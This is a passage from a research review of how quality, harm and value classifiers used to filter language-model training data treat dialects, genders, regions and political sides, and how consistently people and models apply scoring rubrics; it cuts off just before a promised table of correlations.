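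Classifiers also learn shortcuts. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a 2025 paper on quality filtering, a classifier came to score short texts higher because the texts in its high-quality reference set were short. The researchers retrained it on longer examples to remove the effect. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes a way to look for such shortcuts, which is to rank the same documents with two classifiers and read the 20 that rise most and the 20 that fall most between the two rankings. A developer could compare a scorer with its distilled copy in the same way.

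### School newspapers and annotators' attitudes

Filters favoured the writing of some social groups even before they used written rubrics. GPT-3's developers trained a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, then used it to favour pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

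Each of these effects was small. Doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by about one percentage point, as did adding 17 points to the share of adults with degrees. All the school and area characteristics together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which would affect both of the invented posts. The filter also gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, so its scores had little relation to accuracy.

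Annotators' attitudes can have a similar effect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Maarten Sap and others, 2022), cited by Gururangan and colleagues, found that Perspective API's scores matched the attitudes of conservative white women among the annotators, who tended to see African American dialects as more toxic. Value labels raise the same concern in the opposite political direction, since most of the people who labelled the moral tweets for Hoover and colleagues were left of centre.

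*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to 10.3 million websites, using each site's "about" page to find out who ran it and where. It tested ten filters, including mechanical rules on length, repetition and symbols. Those rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% from legal sites. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Some filters that select English text treat each page as having only one language, so they also removed English pages from countries where English is not the main language.

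### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 mostly English corpora for African American Language (AAL) with a classifier trained on tweets. It labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAL, far below AAL speakers' share of the US population. In FineWeb-Edu, which the researchers treated separately as a baseline for strictly educational text, the figure was 0.0009%, about a thirtieth of the share in the unfiltered FineWeb.

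The C4 corpus exists both with and without its word-list filter, which allows a more direct comparison. The filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAL. Some of that removal was intentional, since annotators found more offensive and stereotyped text in the unfiltered version.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automated filters on web texts labelled as AAL or White Mainstream English. Thirteen were more likely to keep the White Mainstream English texts. The 16 included FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two methods that prompt a language model to judge quality. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains so little AAL.

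There are two reasons to doubt this result. The AAL texts were on average about a third shorter, and some filters are more likely to keep longer texts. More seriously, the classifier often mistook other text for AAL. Three AAL speakers read a sample of the C4 documents it had labelled, and found features of AAL in only 23% of those it had given a probability of 0.9 or more. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The filter test used web texts with a probability of at least 0.8. If the error rate was similar there, most of the "AAL" texts were something else, possibly including lists of search terms, which a good quality filter should remove.

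The same errors suggest that genuine AAL is even rarer in these corpora than the published shares indicate, unless the classifier also missed a lot of it. Lowering a filter's threshold might not help, because the annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAL features were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those seemed machine-written, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A developer who wants a model to understand AAL speakers would do better to look for transcripts of real conversations, which most of the filters rated above song lyrics and tweets. Whether the model should also write in AAL is a separate question, and Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that didn't.

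### Whom harm filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web text that mentions people listed in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped these people by gender and origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions that five of the filters removed.

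| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

All five filters aimed at harm, including two toxicity classifiers not shown here, removed mentions of women at the highest rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filtering systematically worsens women's underrepresentation, but the effect on the overall balance is tiny. Women make up 20.6% of the Western people mentioned, and the list of sexual words reduces this to 20.3%. The filter based on Reddit links raises it to 23.9%, so a corpus that passed through both would probably mention proportionally more women than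 the raw web.

The harm filters affected some women more than others. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed, though it was not among the most common for Western women in the unfiltered text. The filters also removed some mentions by mistake. The phrase "married to" was among the five most common matches for the list of slurs. The study covers only people notable enough for Wikidata, which lists more men than women and more Westerners than non-Westerners.

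A follow-up looked at groups as well as named people. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harm. These are the shares of sentences that the most sensitive systems flagged:

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
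| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates cover only sentences that had already triggered at least one of the four filters, so they don't describe the web as a whole. They also don't show that the flags were wrong. If more of the web's writing about transgender people is pornographic, an unbiased filter for sexual content would flag more of it.

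To see whether the flags were justified, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. This suggests that the systems remove far too much, though many of the sentences were chosen because the systems disagreed on them. Agreement between the students was only moderate (a kappa of 0.46), and the study doesn't report whether mistaken flags were more common for some groups.

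The students' instructions are worth copying because they covered both the harm that keeping a sentence could cause and the harm that removing it could cause. Most safety rubrics cover only the first. The two concerns sometimes conflicted. The students marked 41 sentences for removal because they turned sex workers into commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers invisible, and both groups included advertisements. The harm of removal is obvious for a page that describes how a doctor examines a wart, since patients would lose useful information.

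### Why an imbalance in the corpus is not a bias in the rubric

For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had two language models label samples from six training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered mix | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
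| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3's sample conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3's ranked answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance is by far the largest in the two datasets for final tuning. An earlier version of the paper gave left-to-right ratios between 3 and 12, so the size of the imbalance is less certain than its direction.

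The prompt bases the judgement of political leaning on partisan vocabulary, policy positions and the choice of what to cover. It lists "death tax" as a right-leaning term and "estate tax" as a left-leaning one, but "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, and an accountant of any politics would use it. The prompt also defines left and right partly by the views of the two main American parties, which makes it awkward to apply to a British or Indian page. If one model labels a document left or right and the other labels it neutral, the document counts as political. If one labels it left and the other right, Gemma 4's label is used.

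On 2,923 American news articles with labels based on expert judgement, the pair of models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but 59% of the left-leaning ones. That gap would make the audit understate the left's lead. On 145 documents from the Dolma data, the models did better, at 89% and 81%. This second test had no neutral documents, though the audit labels about 94% of Dolma 3 neutral. If the models wrongly labelled 1% of neutral documents as left-leaning, these errors would make up about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

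The team also tried to confirm the imbalance without the classifier by counting documents from news outlets with a known leaning. About 85% of the matching documents in Dolma 3 came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list were left-leaning, and the team counted only documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right. The check supports the direction of the imbalance but is not fully independent.

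Even a perfectly measured imbalance in the filtered corpus would not show that a rubric is biased. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 left-leaning and 500 right-leaning documents, all equally honest. An honesty filter that keeps 40% of each group treats both sides alike and leaves 400 and 200, which is still a 2 to 1 imbalance. A filter that keeps 20% of the left-leaning documents and 40% of the right-leaning ones leaves 200 of each, even though it is biased against the left-leaning documents.

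To find political bias in a rubric, a developer therefore has to compare how it scores the two sides, not count what is in the corpus. If the documents are real, a difference in scores may reflect a difference in honesty rather than bias. Swapping party names within a sentence avoids this problem. "The governor, a Democrat, hid the report" should get the same score as the same sentence with "a Republican". The safety rubric that deducts points for any mention of politics might pass this test and still remove more documents from whichever side writes about politics more openly.

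### One rubric in several societies

The best test of cultural bias would be to have annotators in several countries score the same pages with the same rubric. There is little such evidence for value rubrics on web pages. Stranisci and colleagues note that earlier research found that judgements of harm differ substantially between cultures, and that their own two annotators could not capture these differences.

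Most of the related work adapts filters to other languages instead. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) tried the English-trained FineWeb-Edu classifier on Portuguese documents. Its scores differed from those of a language model that had labelled the documents directly, so the team trained a new classifier on 120,000 labelled Portuguese documents. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a similar attempt to replicate the educational filter in Arabic. Retraining deals with bias in the classifier but not in the rubric's wording, because a translated rubric can still reflect one country's idea of what schools should teach.

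The three guardrails have developers on different continents, and their written policies clearly affect what they flag. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two thirds of Llama Guard's objections concerned intellectual property or privacy, while almost a quarter of those from Qwen3Guard, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, concerned politically sensitive topics. Yet all three flagged mentions of Western Europe less often, and mentions of Central America more often, than mentions of other regions. Llama Guard flagged 6.5% of mentions of Western Europe and 95.9% of mentions of Central America.

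Stranisci and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a bias despite their different origins. For Central America, though, the guardrails were probably just reacting to sexual content, since the list of sexual words matched 99.3% of those sentences. If so, the bias lies mainly in web text about Central Americans, and changing the rubric would not remove it.

The web is not a representative sample of humanity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an active minority writes most of it, and that people in rich, educated, Western democracies are overrepresented in that minority. Standard benchmarks may not reveal the effects of this imbalance. *FineVision* (2025) cites a study of captioned images in which keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centred tests but made the model worse at understanding other cultures.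 A developer who chose filters by those scores would have chosen the English-only filter despite this loss.

### What developers could do about it

One proposal is to choose a single standard and state it openly. Gururangan and colleagues argue that every selection of text favours some view of good language, so developers should at least say which one they adopted and why. A single standard is also practical, since a filter has to make one decision about each page. The strongest objection is that openness doesn't make a standard fair to people who had no part in writing it. Those people also can't easily avoid its effects, because many developers train models on the same filtered corpus.

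Another option is to have several groups of annotators apply the rubric and to report each group's scores separately. Deas and colleagues want AAL speakers involved in choosing data, and Stranisci and colleagues want developers to consult the groups whose identities filters remove. But members of a group may disagree. The three AAL speakers in *Data Caricatures* agreed well on whether a text contained AAL features (a kappa of 0.75) and on whether a native speaker had written it (0.62). On whether it reinforced stereotypes, their agreement was slightly worse than chance (−0.02). The researchers had deliberately defined "stereotype" loosely to capture personal views, so clearer instructions might have raised agreement. Still, one combined score for AAL speakers would have hidden nearly all of this disagreement. Separate scores seem most useful where members of a group know something that outsiders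 don't, such as whether a dialect is genuine.

Some researchers give priority to disclosure. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political content of their data rather than balance it, since giving every opinion equal space would mean including apologists for Nazism. Stranisci and colleagues want each word list to come with figures for how often it flags different groups. A developer could similarly publish its value document, along with the share of pages it keeps from each dialect, region and political side. Developers have been disclosing less, however. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that recent ones usually describe their filters only in general terms.

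Publishing a rubric does not by itself change what the rubric removes. The FineWeb team released its educational prompt, labels and classifier, and FineWeb-Edu still has the lowest share of African American Language of any corpus that Deas and colleagues examined. However, they could only do their audit because the corpus was public, and the problem has to be measured before it can be fixed.

The last proposal is to score narrower properties. The Portuguese team found that language models labelled "quality" inconsistently because the word is ambiguous, so it built separate classifiers for educational, scientific and toxic content. Narrow questions also make bias easier to locate, since a score for grammar can't be mistaken for a score for kindness. But a narrow question can still be hard to answer consistently. In the political audit, two annotators judged documents' stances on particular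 policies with a kappa of 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy.

Narrow scores also leave the dispute unsettled. The invented post about the brother's children might get full marks for care and low marks for mainstream grammar. Someone still has to decide whether grammar should count, and it shouldn't count towards a score of moral content.

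## How consistently do people and models apply the same rubric?

Two readers may give the same page different scores under the same rubric. The readers can be two people, a person and a model, or two models, and a single model may also score the same page differently on two occasions. Good agreement in one of these comparisons doesn't guarantee good agreement in another.

### Two people

*Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (Arora, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) studied framing, the choice of which aspects of a subject to emphasise, using 15 frames such as "economic" and "crime and punishment". Two of the researchers labelled 600 news photographs and could give each one several frames. Their labels had an alpha of 0.39 and an average Jaccard index of 0.61. The Jaccard index is the number of frames both people chose divided by the number that either chose. If one person sees crime and public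 opinion in a picture of a protest and the other sees only crime, the index is 1/2. The index counts partial overlap and, unlike alpha, doesn't subtract chance agreement, so the same labels score much higher.

Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, studied how journalists use time to persuade, for example by invoking a lost golden age or an approaching deadline. Two to four annotators labelled each sentence in about 50 articles per language. The researchers measured agreement on sentences and then on whole articles, where each annotator's labels for an article were all the frames they had marked in its sentences. The table shows alpha for sentences and for articles.

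| | English, sentences | English, articles | German, sentences | German, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any temporal framing | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average of eight frames | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Urgency | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Appeal to a past event | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Agreement usually rises at the article level because an article's label ignores where the framing occurs. If one annotator marks urgency in sentence 12 and another marks it in sentence 13, they disagree about two sentences but agree about the article. Labeling whole articles doesn't help when annotators disagree about what counts as urgency, and it can lower agreement because one stray mark in a 45-sentence article changes the label of the whole article. That may be why agreement on appeals to past events fell in English.

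Annotators also agreed more on a yes-or-no label for an article than on a count. Their counts of framed sentences in an English article differed by 5.7 on average, and the average English article in the corpus has 7.3 such sentences. Developers can expect more disagreement when they score how much of a property a page contains than when they record only whether it is present.

Averaging over people raises agreement for a different reason, which is that individual quirks partly cancel out. If two people's scores have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate panels of k people should have a correlation of:

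kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.40 and panels of nine, this gives 3.6/4.2, or about 0.86. The formula assumes that annotators' quirks are independent. Nine annotators with the same background may share a bias, which averaging will not remove.

Researchers can also raise agreement by narrowing the question. Annotators labeling temporal framing often disagreed about whether the persuasion in a quotation came from the journalist or the speaker, so Mahmoud and colleagues told them to skip quotations. A rubric for stance can't exclude quotations, because scorers have to separate the author's view from the views the author quotes.

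### One reader, twice

A model may give different verdicts when it judges the same text more than once. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge the same chatbot answers three times. Agreement across the three runs (alpha) was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3, the most consistent model. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases.

Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. The scores still depend on the wording of the prompt. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and used each one at zero temperature to sort 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%. A majority vote over ten wordings removed about 90% of the variation in agreement between prompts and raised accuracy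 by about 9%, at ten times the cost. Few developers could afford that for a whole corpus, but they could for the sample of labels that trains a distilled classifier. (GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.)

People also label the same text differently at different times, though researchers rarely measure this. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven plot functions, then repeated the task twice over the following months. The expert had designed the scheme, yet kappa between the repeated labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. Repeated runs of three current models reached 0.50 to 0.85, but those runs were close together in time. The study tested only one human reader, and its labels had names but no definitions, so the figures may not apply to a detailed rubric.

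### People and models

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, took a yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies. They labelled 100 texts per task without discussing them, and 13 models and 165 crowd workers followed the same instructions. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other, and better than the crowd workers did. The models also tended to disagree with the students, and with each other, on the texts that divided the students.

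There is evidence that models notice more moral content than people do. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) combined more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts, and compared them with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The labels recorded which of the five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, each text expresses.

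The researchers did not assume that the majority is right. Their Bayesian method estimates two things together: how likely each text is to express a foundation, and how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. To see how it works, suppose that a tenth of tweets appeal to loyalty, and that two annotators each miss half of those and wrongly mark 10% of the rest. One of them marks a particular tweet and the other doesn't. The two possibilities then have these weights:

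- loyalty present: 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025
- loyalty absent: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081

The probability that the tweet appeals to loyalty is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.081), or about 24%. If we add a model that misses 20% of such tweets and wrongly marks 16% of the others, and it marks this tweet, the weights become 0.020 and 0.013, and the probability rises to 61%.

By this method, people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, and models missed 19.4%. People wrongly marked a given foundation as present in 10.1% of the texts that lacked it, and models did so in 16.1%. However, the researchers added each model to the pool as an extra annotator, so the model's own labels helped to determine the right answers, as in the example. Tweets had fewer than four human annotators on average, so adding one more could noticeably change those answers.

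Skorski and Landowska also asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people did. The expert sided with the models in most cases, but the paper gives no count. In one printed example, the writer calls someone's behaviour "immoral and extremely disrespectful", but no annotator marked any foundation. Claude marked all five, including purity on the ground that a therapist's duty of confidentiality is sacred. The annotators seem to have missed an explicit moral judgement, but five foundations is surely too many.

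This review can't settle whether models over-detect moral content. It covered only posts where the models had found more, so it could reveal what people missed but not what the models did. The models' labels may also have swayed the expert. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an annotator who saw models' labels for 40 public comments revised 21 of the original labels, and 12 of the revisions matched an interpretation that a model had offered. Some of these may have been improvements, since the annotator said that evidence quoted by a model showed that one earlier label was too narrow. A fairer test would also include posts where the models had not found more, and would hide who gave each label.

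An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), found the opposite, that models miss most appeals to some foundations. It counted a text as moral if any one annotator had marked it. The table shows how much Claude Sonnet 4 missed under each rule.

| | Any annotator's mark counts | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Care, tweets | 25.4% | 7.2% |
| Loyalty, tweets | 67.6% | 20.1% |
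| Purity, tweets | 64.6% | 7.8% |
| Loyalty, Reddit | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Purity, Reddit | 69.5% | 7.9% |

If one annotator's mark is enough to label a text as having moral content, the model is scored as missing moral content whenever it doesn't repeat a careless mark. The Bayesian method usually discounts a lone mark. The model and the collections of texts were the same, so the rule for resolving human disagreement probably accounts for most of the difference.

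*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models over-detect moralizing, which it defines as using a moral value to support a demand, such as an appeal to fairness in a call for equal pay. Two student assistants, three experts and five models judged 150 German passages with the same detailed instructions. The students found moralizing in 23 to 24% of the passages, the experts in 38% on average, and the models in 59%. Across all prompts, the models made 729 false alarms and 85 misses, measured against the human majority.

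In some of the false alarms, a model mistakenly reacted to words such as "duty" or "wrong" in a neutral report or a quotation. Historical accounts of plague and war often caused this error, so models may also make it on pages like the massacre history. Other false alarms were on borderline passages that a reasonable person could also have marked. In 12 cases, at least 80% of the model runs disagreed with at least 80% of the people, and Becker and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 as borderline.

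Both readings seem partly right. Annotators often miss moral content, and models sometimes flag it where there is none. In a corpus where moral content is rare, these false alarms matter more than the misses.

### The audit of the safety classifier

A distilled classifier and a much stronger model can disagree far more than two people do. Minder and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 re-score 975 documents that the released safety classifier had scored 5, and 1,000 of the other flagged documents, which had scored 3 or 4.

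| Classifier's score | Share of distinct documents | Result of re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed as severe, 61% benign (0 or 1) |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |

A document whose score drops below 3 is no longer harmful by the team's definition. If the samples are representative, at least three fifths of all flagged documents drop below 3.

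Opus scored 36% of the top-scoring documents between 2 and 4. Another strong model might draw some boundaries differently, which could explain part of that disagreement. Opus scored another 61% at 0 or 1, and differing boundaries can't explain those scores because typical false alarms were harmless pages such as domain-registration records.

The audit didn't measure false negatives, as Minder and colleagues point out, because the classifier had scored every document in both samples 3 or higher. Opus raised only 3 of the 1,000 documents with a classifier score of 3 or 4 to a 5, but severe documents are so rare that even small rates matter. By Opus's scores, severe documents that the classifier scored 5 make up about 0.027% of the corpus, and those it scored 3 or 4 add another 0.011%. If one in 1,000 of the documents in the 95.3% of the corpus that scored below 3 were severe, they would make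 up 0.095% of the corpus, and the classifier would have missed about 70% of all severe documents.

Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would require reading about 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged documents and finding no severe ones. That is a modest amount of work for a strong model, and the team would have learned from it how much harmful text went without a reflection.

### Why most flags for a rare property are wrong

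The audit's result is less surprising in light of some arithmetic. Suppose that 1% of documents endorse cruelty, and that a scorer finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. In 10,000 documents:

- 100 endorse cruelty, and the scorer flags 90 of them;
- 9,900 don't, and the scorer flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents, or about 15%, really endorse cruelty. The result depends heavily on how common the property is:

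| Share of documents with the property | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Researchers often build test sets in which the property is common, because otherwise they would have to label thousands of pages to find a few examples. A scorer whose flags are 95% correct on a balanced test set may therefore flag mostly the wrong pages on the web. If 1% of web pages have the property, even perfect recall would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. To make 90% of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1%.

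Another option is to have a second scorer check every flag. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 true cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be correct. Nakamura and colleagues found that models tend to have trouble with the same texts, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

If 10% of texts express a moral foundation, the average error rates from the Bayesian study imply that 36% of the models' marks are correct, compared with 34% of people's. By this estimate, the models mark more texts than people do, but their marks are no less likely to be correct. If only 1% of texts express the foundation, about 95% of the marks by either group would be wrong.

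Rare labels also make agreement between models look better than it is. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labelled the same answers with identical prompts, and kappa averaged 0.12. Raw agreement on one label was high because all three nearly always chose "false", but they disagreed on which answers deserved a "true". Agreement also varied by label in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), where four models labelling Bengali social media posts agreed moderately on sentiment, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.56, but no better than chance on sarcasm.

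### Error or difference of judgement

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) defines an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip or a misread instruction. Annotators can also disagree for valid reasons. Suppose a rubric asks what a reader who followed a text would do. If a guide recommends withholding supper, an annotator who rates it well because it contains the word "gently" has made an error. But two annotators who disagree about whether a blunt obituary is unkind may both have good reasons.

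*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) compares annotators' labels with the consensus and with the annotators' own later judgement. On ambiguous texts, annotators disagreed with the consensus more often but were less likely to consider their own label a mistake (odds ratio 0.68). This suggests that many people who disagree with the majority on an unclear text are not being careless.

Some apparent disagreements about values come from unclear instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified vague instructions, people agreed more with each other and with the models. But if people still disagree when the instructions are clear, adding more rules may just impose one group's answer on the others.

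A single kappa can't distinguish these cases. A developer would have to publish more detailed results:

| Pattern in the labels | Likely explanation | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| People agree closely, and the scorer differs | Scorer error | Agreement between people next to their agreement with the scorer |
| An annotator gives a different label the second time | A slip or an unclear text | Repeated labels from the same person |
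| One annotator scores nearly everything higher | A stable difference in standards | Each annotator's labels, under an anonymous identifier |
| People and models split on the same texts | Ambiguity in the text or the rubric | Every label for each text |
| Disagreement shrinks after a rewording | A gap in the rubric | Agreement before and after, on new texts |

Nine people rated 300 model answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) and agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between their scores. If a model judge gave very different scores, variation among the human raters could hardly explain the difference. Few value rubrics will produce correlations that high, and for most of them a developer will need several kinds of evidence from the table.

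Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several models and sending the texts they disagree on to people. This finds gaps in a rubric with little effort, but it misses mistakes that all the models share. If every model scored a neutral history of a plague as moralizing, no person would review it. Reviewers should therefore also get a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

### When a different scorer changes the conclusion

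Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils. Trained people had scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave the programme an effect of 0.44. When eight language models scored the essays with the same rubric, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the original ones (0.73) did not give the closest estimate of the effect. Yang and Wang also reanalysed a study that found that Russian state television credits officials with good economic news. Some models reproduced this finding, while results from others suggested that it blames officials for bad news.

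In the same paper, Yang and Wang use a simulation to explain how this can happen. They generated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raises the risk of a side effect, with a true effect of 1.0, and had three artificial annotators label them.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects mainly in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
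| Misses side effects mainly in patients who did not | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate of the difference between the two groups because its errors fell equally on both. These errors made the difference look smaller, but they distorted it less than other annotators' errors, which fell more heavily on one group.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' labels lead to wrong conclusions, using 37 labelling tasks, 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses. Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from small models about half the time. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models. Scoring values is more like classifying ideology and framing than detecting humour. The models tested are now old,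 and better ones made fewer errors, but even highly accurate models sometimes led to wrong conclusions. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk, so a rubric that people apply consistently can still give misleading results when a model applies it.

Baumann and colleagues found that the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, which seems to conflict with Liu's results. But they also found that someone who tried a few models and paraphrases could produce a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real effect. So the wording can change a particular result, even though no style of prompt is reliably safer. A developer should choose the scorer and prompt before seeing which ones give the preferred answer.

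Analyses that used only 100 human labels had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30 to 40% for analyses that mixed human and model labels without a correction. But small samples can easily miss real effects, and even with 1,000 human labels about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

Errors in scoring training data are most dangerous when a developer compares two kinds of text. Suppose that 2% of pages in both a news corpus and a forum corpus endorse cruelty, and that the scorer misses 10% of those pages in the news and 40% in the forums, where the cruelty is often a joke. Even with no false alarms, the measured rates would be 1.8% for the news and 1.2% for the forums. The developer would wrongly conclude that the forums are kinder, and could discover the mistake only by checking a random sample from each corpus by hand.

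## Do value scores measure a stable property of the document?

Long before language models existed, psychologists had to ask whether a score measures the property it is named after, a problem they call construct validity. They can't observe anxiety directly, so they can't check an anxiety test against it. Kindness in a document can't be observed directly either, and the closest available standard is readers' ratings, which can also be wrong.

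### What construct validity requires

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed checking a test against everything that theory predicts about the property it is meant to measure. They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam, and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of how tense they are. The test could measure anxiety, but ambitious students might also sweat over a failed exam. If the test barely correlates with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation for the scores.

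Applied to a document score, this approach leads to four tests:

1. The score rises with other measures of the same property, such as careful readers' ratings.
2. It stays apart from measures of other properties, such as length or formality.
3. It survives changes to the text that leave the property alone.
4. It responds to changes that alter the property.

A score needs to pass all four tests. A scorer that gave every page a 3 would pass the third, and one that counted words like "gently" might do well on the first.

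Correlations can set rough limits on a score's validity. If creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a good laboratory measure of creativity would suggest that at least 36% is relevant. Cronbach and Meehl therefore want researchers to estimate how valid a test is rather than declare it valid. The first calculation would work for a kindness score's correlation with formality only if kindness and formality were unrelated in web text, which they may not be. The third and fourth tests avoid this problem because the researcher changes the text and knows what changed.

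Another check is to compare scores between groups that are expected to differ. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a test of attitudes to the church, but the groups should overlap, since some churchgoers dislike their church. If a kindness score perfectly separated hospice websites from motoring forums, it would probably reflect the type of website rather than the kindness of each document.

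Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Nearly perfect repeatability, almost no correlation

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared a language model's scores for texts from the European Commission's public consultation on regulating AI with the writers' ratings of their own views. Of the 857 participants, 348 had both submitted a text and rated, from 0 to 5, their concern about safety, their concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI decisions. A large Qwen 3.5 model scored each text five times on the same three subjects. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores due to differences between texts rather than runs, exceeded 0.99 on all three.

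The researchers then asked four diagnostic questions:

- **Correspondence:** do the text score and the survey answer refer to the same quantity?
- **Convergence and discrimination:** does the score follow its own survey question, and follow it more closely than the others?
- **Systematic divergence:** do the gaps between the two measures form a pattern?
- **Downstream robustness:** do the relationships that theory predicts hold up across different analyses and groups?

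The answer to the second question is in these correlations:

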